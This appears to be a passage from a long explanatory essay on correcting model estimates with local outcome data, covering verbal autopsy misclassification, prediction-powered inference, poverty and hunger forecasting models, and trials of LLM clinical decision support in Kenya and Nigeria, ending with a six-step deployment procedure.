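An analyst with a random local sample may not need the Rogan–Gladen formula. If half of all households are short of food, 400 random interviews measure that rate to within about 5 percentage points. Using the same interviews to estimate the model's sensitivity (0.5) and specificity (0.9), and then correcting the model's national rate, gives a margin of about 10 points. The formula is more useful when the checked records are not a random sample but still show how the model errs. For example, a hospital's records can't show what share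 of a country's deaths are due to malaria, but they may show how often a program misclassifies malaria as pneumonia.

### Causes of death from interviews

The best-developed correction of this kind is for verbal autopsy, which countries use when a doctor hasn't certified the cause of death. Interviewers ask relatives about the dead person's symptoms, a computer program assigns a cause, and researchers add up the results to estimate the share of deaths from each disease.

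To measure the programs' errors, the Child Health and Mortality Prevention Surveillance (CHAMPS) network takes small tissue samples from children who have died at its sites in Africa and Bangladesh. A panel of specialists decides the cause of death from the samples, laboratory tests and medical records. Researchers can then compare the panel's answers with the programs', which are based on interviews with the families. The panel also sees the interviews, which may make the two agree slightly more often.

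With several causes, the correction needs a table of errors, which gives the share of deaths from each true cause that the program assigns to every possible cause. The calculation has one equation for each cause the program can assign:

share assigned to a cause = sum over true causes of (share of those deaths that the program assigns to it × true share)

With two causes of death, the correction is the Rogan–Gladen formula. Datta and colleagues developed the statistical method, and *Correcting for Verbal Autopsy Misclassification Bias in Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates* (Fiksel and colleagues, 2023) explains how to use it.

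In *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms*, Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues (2026) corrected the results of interviews about 1,192 newborn deaths across Mozambique. The table combines the results of three programs.

| Cause of newborn deaths | Uncorrected | Corrected | 95% range after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection (sepsis, meningitis and others) | 26% | 58% | 47–68% |
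| Complications during birth | 25% | 13% | 6–22% |
| Prematurity | 29% | 12% | 6–18% |

The correction more than doubled infection's share of newborn deaths because the programs rarely recognise infection. Across all the CHAMPS countries, they identified only 12% to 22% of newborn deaths from infection and assigned 31% to 44% of these deaths to prematurity. A health ministry that relied on the uncorrected figures would have made prematurity its priority. For children aged 1 to 59 months, the correction raised the share of deaths from malaria and lowered the share from pneumonia, but most of the corrected ranges included the uncorrected figures.

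The correction applies only to totals. It implies that many of the deaths labelled as prematurity were really infections, but not which ones.

### Why the errors differ between countries

One of the three programs, the Expert Algorithm, recognised 6% of newborn deaths from infection in South Africa and 31% in Kenya. It works through a ranked list of causes and stops at the first one whose criteria the symptoms meet, and infection is near the bottom of the list. In a group of 61 deaths from infection, 37 met the program's criteria for infection, but 35 of these also met the criteria for a cause higher on the list, so the program assigned only two to infection.

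Missing answers caused other differences. To diagnose a lack of oxygen at birth, the program needs the number of minutes before the baby first cried. Interviewers did not have this number for 7 of 20 deaths in Kenya and 11 of 17 in South Africa, and the program assigned these deaths to prematurity instead. Better interviewing would fix this, but it would also make a correction based on the old interviews out of date.

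Researchers first pooled the CHAMPS records from all countries, which assumes that a program makes the same errors everywhere. A separate table for each country avoids this assumption but leaves too little data in each table. *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* (Pramanik, Zeger and colleagues, 2023) covers 570 newborn deaths from six countries, sorted into five true causes and five assigned causes. That is fewer than four deaths per cell on average, and 32% of the cells were empty.

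Their model describes a program's errors with two kinds of numbers. Accuracy is the chance that the program recognises a given cause from its symptoms. Pull is the chance that it picks a given cause when it fails to recognise the true one. If the program recognises 20% of infections and its pull towards prematurity is 0.4, it will assign 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%, of infection deaths to prematurity. For five causes, this takes nine numbers instead of 20. The model lets each country's errors differ from the shared pattern as far as that country's records support.

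In the 2026 study, country-specific estimates were 34% to 38% closer than pooled estimates to the observed error rates for newborns. That comparison uses the same records that the team fitted the model to, so it favours the more flexible model. When the 2023 study withheld each country in turn, the two approaches gave similar central estimates, but the country-specific model gave a wider and more accurate range. For a country without tissue samples, that model therefore can't predict which way the country differs from the average, but its range allows for a difference.

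Even in Mozambique, which has its own tissue samples, the correction assumes that the programs make the same errors on deaths across the country as on the CHAMPS deaths, many of which happened in hospitals. A doctor may have given a diagnosis to a family whose baby died in hospital, but probably not to one whose baby died at home. If the programs recognise infections less often after home deaths, the true share could be even higher than 58%. Checking this would take tissue samples from a random selection of deaths across the country, which would be very expensive. Many newborns also die of several conditions at once, which Gilbert and colleagues allow for in *Multi-Cause Calibration of Verbal Autopsy–Based Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates* (2023).

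### Combining many predictions with a few measurements

Prediction-powered inference is a method for estimating an average from a large number of predictions and a small random sample of measured outcomes:

estimate = average prediction everywhere + average of (measured − predicted) in the sample

Suppose a model predicts that, on average, 30% of people are short of food across a country's 10,000 villages. Interviewers visit 200 random villages, where the model predicted 31%, and find 42%. The model was 11 points too low in the sample, so adding those 11 points to the national prediction gives a corrected estimate of 41%.

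Combining the model with the visits makes the estimate more precise. If the true rate varies between villages with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 200 visits alone give a margin of 2.8 points. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the combined estimate has a margin of about 1.4 points, which would take 800 visits without the model. If the model were exactly 11 points too low everywhere, the sample would remove the whole error.

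Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues showed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that the resulting ranges are valid whatever model produced the predictions. Bad predictions can still make the ranges wider than those from the measurements alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the predictions a weight that falls towards zero as they become less useful. With very small samples, even this may not help. Song, Kluger and colleagues showed in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) that, for normally distributed data, the predictions help only if their correlation with the outcomes exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of measurements. With 27 measurements, the threshold is 0.2. They also warn against correcting a model with records that helped to train it. Its errors on those records are unusually small, so the correction will be too small and the range too narrow.

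*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* tests the method on satellite estimates of wealth in ten African countries that the network had not seen in training. On the survey's wealth index, the network's predictions averaged 0.115, while the true average was −0.049. With random samples of 200 surveyed places, adding the network's predictions through *PPI++* cut the squared error to 31% of what the samples gave alone. Matching that accuracy without the predictions would take about 645 surveyed places.

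The team also adapted the network's predictions to the new countries. They divided the 200 places into groups and adjusted each group's predictions with a simple correction fitted to the other groups, so no place helped to correct its own prediction. The squared error fell to 26%. However, the target was a single average for all ten countries, so the test doesn't show how well 200 measurements would work for one country, or 20 for each.

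### Surveying only the doubtful places

An agency deciding which villages get aid needs more than a national average. Pettersson and colleagues' satellite map put a fifth of poor neighbourhoods above the poverty line. They use a small local survey to attach a range to each prediction. They measure how far the model's original ranges miss the surveyed wealth, then adjust all the ranges so that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, contain the true value. The median range was 28.7 points wide on a 100-point scale.

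If the poverty line is 20, a neighbourhood with a range of 5 to 15 gets aid and one with a range of 30 to 55 doesn't. Interviewers visit a neighbourhood with a range of 12 to 38 because the range includes the poverty line. When the team limited errors to 5% among the poor and 5% among the rest, the method could classify 69% of neighbourhoods without a visit. In simulations for 17 countries, each using a model trained only on other countries, this approach delivered more aid per eligible recipient, on average, than surveying everyone or giving money to everyone.

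The error limits apply to the whole population and may not hold for particular groups within it. They also depend on the survey resembling the places where the agency uses the map. Pettersson and colleagues recommend a small, recent survey in each new region and a fresh one when conditions change.

### When to refit a poverty model

Many governments use a proxy means test to decide who receives benefits. This is a model that predicts whether a household is poor from facts such as its size, its number of rooms and whether it has indoor plumbing. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) measured how quickly these tests go out of date, using ten years of national surveys from four African countries. With current data, the error rate, which covers poor households left out and better-off ones included, averaged 42.4%. It rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update.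 Programmes typically update their data every five to eight years, by which time the error rate is about a fifth to a third higher.

The increase has two causes. The link between household facts and poverty changes, for example when mobile phones become cheap enough for poor families to own, and the recorded facts go out of date as children are born and families move house. Aiken and colleagues found that outdated facts did about three times as much damage as an outdated model. A few thousand new interviews are enough to refit the model, but updating the facts means visiting every household on the register. After weighing survey costs against misdirected benefits, they recommend that most programmes do both every one to three years.

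*A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) cites a study from Burkina Faso in which a proxy means test initially identified poor households more accurately than rankings by their communities. Both methods had become less accurate after one year, but the community rankings were then the better of the two. *A hybrid approach* also suggests starting from the old model's weights when refitting, which makes better use of a small new sample than discarding them.

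Refitting a model doesn't help with a sudden shock if none of the inputs respond to it. A family that loses its harvest still has the same roof, number of rooms and schooling. The World Bank's Data Blog reports that all types of model fail in similar ways here because the inputs don't reflect the loss. A poverty model could therefore miss the effects of a drought even if an agency refits it every year.

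### Choosing which places to measure

All of these methods need a sample that represents the places where the model is used. The simplest way to get one is to list every village and choose at random, including villages where the model predicts no harm. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) documents that satellite wealth estimates err differently in towns and in the countryside, so a small sample should include a set number of places from each.

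Interviewers often go only where they can travel safely. Suppose 80% of a country's people live in safe areas, where 20% are short of food, and the rest live in conflict areas, where 60% are. The national rate is 28%, but a model predicts 20% everywhere. If the agency interviews 400 households in safe areas, it finds 20%, with a margin of about 4 points, and concludes that the model is right. Interviewing 10,000 households in the same areas would shrink the margin to less than a point and make the agency more confident in a national estimate that is 8 points too low.

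A few interviews in the conflict areas would help far more. If the agency conducts 380 interviews in safe areas and 20 in conflict areas, and weights the two results by population, it can expect an estimate of about 28%, with a margin of error of 5.4 points. The weights are necessary because the conflict areas have 20% of the people but only 5% of the interviews.

Weighting can also adjust for people who refuse to take part, if the survey recorded the traits that make refusal more likely. In the HIV study, 19 of the 244 women declined the test, and they were younger and better educated on average. Giving more weight to similar women who accepted raised the corrected rate only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

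Song and colleagues emphasise that every type of place needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't make up for a group with no records. Weighting also fails if the outcome determines who gets measured, for example if the hungriest families have already left the village. In their tests on house prices, every method, including a plain average of the measured cases, was biased when the chance of having a record depended on the price.

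If the conflict areas are completely out of reach, the share of people there who are short of food could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The 400 interviews in safe areas then show only that the national rate is between about 16% and 36%, before allowing for sampling error.

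## AI decision aids where outcomes are scarce

Local outcomes can correct a model only if somebody pays to collect them. Aid agencies in Somalia and Yemen already use AI to help choose who gets food, and clinics in Kenya use it to help decide how to treat patients. The clinics have much better evidence of what happened to people afterwards.

### Two hunger models

The World Food Programme's HungerMap Live, a public website covering more than 90 countries, has used AI since its launch in January 2020 to estimate hunger where there is too little data. According to allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026), a new version released in April 2026 also forecasts where hunger will get worse, using data on rainfall, flood risk, market prices, conflict and nutrition. WFP staff in Somalia use it to choose which communities to help first and what kind of aid to send.

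HungerMap pointed WFP staff to Burhakaba, a district north-west of Mogadishu, where WFP then gave food to 48,000 people and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. This is evidence that staff acted on the tool, but not that its forecast was right. Dangerously malnourished children fill the district's medical centres, so the clinics could have raised the alarm too. A test of the forecast would also have to cover similar districts that HungerMap ranked low. WFP reaches only about one in ten Somalis in need, so its staff probably see little of those districts.

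The World Bank and its partners have deployed another model in Somalia and Yemen. According to the Bank's *Leveraging data for early detection of food and nutrition crises*, the Yemen results feed into the Joint Monitoring Report, which the Bank issues with four UN agencies and the analysis group ACAPS. *Joint Food Security Monitor* (Lomme and Andrée, 2025) provides the underlying data, which cover 335 areas and draw on food insecurity phases from the IPC and FEWS NET. Governments and donors act on these reports. In February 2026, one supported the first activation of Somalia's National Preparedness Plan, which mobilised $50 million, according to the World Bank.

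Carmichael (2025), who leads the Bank's team, reports in the Food Tank article *Seeing the Signs* that the model was about 80% accurate on past crisis conditions. This figure means little without a baseline, since repeating the last IPC phase was right almost as often across 25 countries. It also measures how well the model reproduces the past, which is easier than forecasting next season.

Forecasts are easier to check when they predict something people can measure directly. CSIS's *AI and Global Food Security* describes a tool, developed by Kenya's drought authority with the University of California, Berkeley, that forecasts acute malnutrition from the authority's own data, rainfall and vegetation. Health workers can check for acute malnutrition by measuring a child's arm, whereas an IPC phase is always a judgement.

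### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to check the patient's record as the officer writes it. A green mark means no concern, a yellow mark offers advice, and a red mark opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer makes every decision.

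In early 2025 Penda randomly gave half its clinicians the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares 39,849 visits. As a substitute for health outcomes, 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Penda also phoned patients after eight days. Of the roughly 39% who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

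A later, larger test of outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days for each of the 9,347 patients analysed. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is therefore consistent with a modest benefit or none. Raters again preferred the notes written with the tool, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher.

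Better notes may not lead to better health if most patients recover anyway, as they did here. Deaths and hospital admissions would be more convincing evidence, but they are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, a trial needs roughly

patients per group = 7.84 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

In the Kenyan trial, 0.4% of patients without the tool and 0.3% of those with it died or went to hospital. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 55,000 patients per group. Agweyu and colleagues likewise cite simulations in which the trial would need more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend it.

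### Who judges the result

In a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, the apparent benefit of a language model depended on who judged it. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers draft a care plan for each of 660 patients, read the model's feedback and revise the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient independently, so the model never affected care. Afterwards the doctor compared the two plans without being told which was which.

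The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. The doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. For 59 patients, academic physicians also reviewed the written records. In their reviews, the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The doctors who had met the same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be chance. These 59 do not represent all patients, because Abaluck and colleagues chose cases where the doctors had rated the original plan as harmful or the two plans as very different. The academics gave more credit for extra treatment of high blood pressure. They may have understood the long-term risks better, or the doctors may have known which patients were unlikely to keep taking the pills.

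The third measure was laboratory testing. The feedback led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. It also led them to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, but only one of each was positive. The tool would have looked considerably better if it had been judged on satisfaction or written records alone.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

Most proposals for using AI in such settings rely on a person to reject bad advice. In Kano, the health workers had been told to expect mistakes. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but their choices were only slightly better than chance. Of the recommendations they followed, 58% brought the plan closer to the doctor's, while 53% of all the recommendations would have done so.

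Training in AI does not prevent deference either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that taught them to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others.

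Clinicians can also ignore good advice. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28%.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, saw a model's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the model's answer in 64% of cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own in 65% of cases where they had been right and it was wrong. Doctors who thought a source supported the model's wrong answer kept their own correct one in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support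 it.

These rates imply a threshold below which a tool does harm. If the model is right with probability q, and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctors', then

gain = 0.292 × 0.64 × q − 0.708 × 0.35 × (1 − q)

The positive term counts wrong answers that doctors correct, and the negative term counts right answers that they abandon. The two terms cancel out when q is about 57%.

| How often the model is right | Doctors' accuracy with the model |
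|---|---|
| 90% | 85% |
| 57% | 71% (same as without it) |
| 50% | 68% |

The exact threshold is uncertain because only 48 cases tested whether doctors would resist wrong advice, and because people may defer less to a tool they have seen fail. But a tool that is right 90% of the time in the source country and 50% of the time in the target country could help reviewers in the first and mislead them in the second, even if they treat its advice the same way in both. Where outcomes are scarce, nobody knows whether the tool is helping or misleading reviewers.

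### Supporting analysts or replacing them

FEWS NET and an international group of researchers both published guidance on AI in 2026. In their *Nature Food* commentary, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security*, Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues (2026) argue for using AI selectively, with expert oversight and strong governance. Data from conflict areas are often sparse, and armed groups may falsify them. According to WorldPop's *Experts call for “human-in-the-loop” AI to safeguard global food security*, the group also wants developers to number each version of a model, independent auditors to accredit models, and analysts to review every forecast.

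*AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) explains FEWS NET's position with three examples. A model trained in the Horn of Africa, where many people herd animals and drought is a main cause of hunger, would be unlikely to work where people grow coffee or work in mines. A global model would have had no precedent for the price rises after Russia invaded Ukraine. When FEWS NET tried to count cattle in East Africa from satellite images, it found none in some places because the satellites passed at noon, when the cattle were under the trees.

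The cattle example is the most persuasive, because anyone who knows herding could find the error without outcome data, just as interviews with farmers exposed the wrong maize setting in Malawi. The Ukraine example is weaker because analysts also struggle with new shocks. In 2020, FEWS NET's own analysts overestimated the effect of Covid-19 on hunger in Yemen and Sudan. FEWS NET has an interest in the answer, and two of its staff helped write the *Nature Food* commentary. But another co-author, Mélissande Machefer, led the broadest machine-learning study of food crises, so the commentary isn't simply a defence of existing jobs.

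The evidence on deference weakens the claim that expert review makes AI safe. None of the experiments involved hunger analysts, who work in groups and have days instead of minutes to decide. But analysts may never learn how many people in a district went hungry, whereas clinicians often learn whether a patient got better.

The first argument for relying more on AI is financial. Devex's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* reports growing interest in AI after US aid cuts crippled hunger monitoring, with no obvious way to replace the funds. Anderson, quoted in the University of Maryland's *AI Can Help Predict Food Crises, but Experts Advise Caution*, says the cuts have put early-warning systems under tremendous pressure to save money with AI. Carmichael points out that household surveys are slow and expensive, while a model can produce frequent updates cheaply. In *Using AI to Fight World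 Hunger*, a report funded by Google's charitable arm, Swanson, Curtis and colleagues (2026) want AI to trigger preapproved aid automatically.

An imperfect model could save lives if an agency has nothing else to go on, but usually the agency still has its last assessment. Suppose 20 of 100 districts will be in crisis and the agency can help ten. Choosing at random would reach two of the 20 on average. If 60% of the districts marked as in crisis in the last assessment still are, choosing ten of those would reach six. If seven of a model's top ten warnings are right, using it would reach seven, which is five more than choosing at random but only one more than using the last assessment. If that assessment is three years old and only 30% of its crisis districts are still in crisis, the model's advantage over it grows to four districts, provided that the model hasn't become outdated too.

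A model also depends on the assessments it is supposed to replace. Even when trained on FEWS NET's assessments, Busker and colleagues' model for the Horn of Africa caught only 20% of new crises in herding areas three months ahead. A poor forecast can be worse than none if a government or donor uses it as grounds to refuse help. Malawi could dispute the drought program's figure in 2016 because it had its own field assessment.

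### How a forecast becomes the record

Cutting surveys can make a model look more accurate, even if it is getting worse. This can happen in four steps:

1. The model predicts phase 3 for a district.
2. The analysts have no recent survey, so they consult the model and classify the district as phase 3.
3. The modellers treat the analysts' classification as ground truth and count the prediction as correct.
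4. They refit the model with this case included, which strengthens the same prediction for similar districts.

If analysts copy the model's answer in a share a of cases, and the model agrees with their independent judgement in a share t of the others, its measured accuracy is

a + (1 − a) × t

Suppose a model agrees with analysts' assessments 70% of the time when they never copy its output. If they copy it half the time because half the surveys have stopped, the same model scores 85%. If they always copy it, it scores 100%.

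Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in food-security analysis, but the conditions for it exist. FEWS NET plans in the long term to guide field analysts with AI-driven reasoning, and the World Bank is improving its model together with the IPC. PreventionWeb reports that an AI system piloted in 37 countries, which forecasts hunger from news articles, also predicts IPC phases. Having an analyst review every forecast does not prevent the problem, and can cause it if the reviewed forecast becomes the record of what happened. Swanson and colleagues expect the outcomes of aid to improve the models over time, but that requires outcomes measured independently of the model and a way to allow for the effect of the aid itself.

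The closest documented example comes from Penda, where managers tracked the share of visits in which AI Consult's final check was still red and told each clinician how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Clinicians may have become better at their jobs, or better at writing notes that don't trigger alerts. Blinded doctors' ratings support the first explanation, but those ratings were also based on the notes.

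Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, grade the visits. Its grades showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' grades. This may be because GPT-4.1 judges notes by the same standards as the tool, or because it grades more consistently than the doctors. AI graders don't always favour AI advice. In Kano, ratings by both GPT-5 and the on-site doctors showed little reduction in harm.

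### A procedure for deployment

These results suggest six steps for an agency that wants to use such a tool. Some have good evidence behind them, others are matters of judgement, and nobody appears to have tested all six together.

1. State the assumptions in terms that local people can check. A farmer can confirm or deny that most maize takes 120 to 140 days to ripen, but not that a model is valid for southern Africa. Malawi's case supports this step, but it also suggests that writing an assumption down isn't enough, because local officials had approved the outdated setting. Giving each assumption an owner and a date for rechecking is a judgement about how to avoid that.

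2. Name someone who can contradict the model, and set a deadline for resolving disputes. Malawi's dispute with its drought insurer, which had no set review process, shows why. The reviewer should have first-hand information and record an opinion before seeing the forecast. Chanda's doctors did this and still abandoned correct answers, so it won't stop deference. It does preserve a judgement that the model did not influence, which modellers can use to score it. Using it this way is an inference from how the loop works.

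3. Fund a random sample of outcomes before launch, including places where the model predicts no harm. This has the strongest support, from both statistical theory and tests. The outcome should be common enough to measure. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 30% to 25% in the share of households short of food takes about 1,250 households per group, against 55,000 patients for the rare events in Kenya. Model use in the Kenyan trial cost four cents a patient, so following people up will probably cost far more than running the tool.

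4. Run the tool alongside current practice before anyone acts on it. The Kano study did this safely with real patients. Penda used a shadow mode, in which the tool checked records without showing clinicians its alerts. Both designs have worked in clinics, but a drought comes only every few years, so one season alongside analysts may test very little. If the old assessments have stopped, the last map can serve as the comparison.

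5. Set an expiry date. Poverty models lose accuracy every year, and Malawi's maize setting became outdated within a few years, so the need for a date has good evidence. The right interval for a hunger model is a judgement, and one year seems a reasonable start. Approval should also lapse when the software changes. Penda can replace the language model inside AI Consult, but the 2026 trial tested only one version.

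6. Limit the tool to reversible decisions until outcomes arrive. It could add a district to the list for a survey or prompt an agency to move food stocks nearer, but it should not remove a district from an aid list or justify refusing a payout. This step is a judgement, and it is difficult to apply when money is short. If WFP can help only one in ten people in need, sending food to one district takes it from another. The agency could relax the limit once the random sample shows that the model finds hungry districts better than the last map does.
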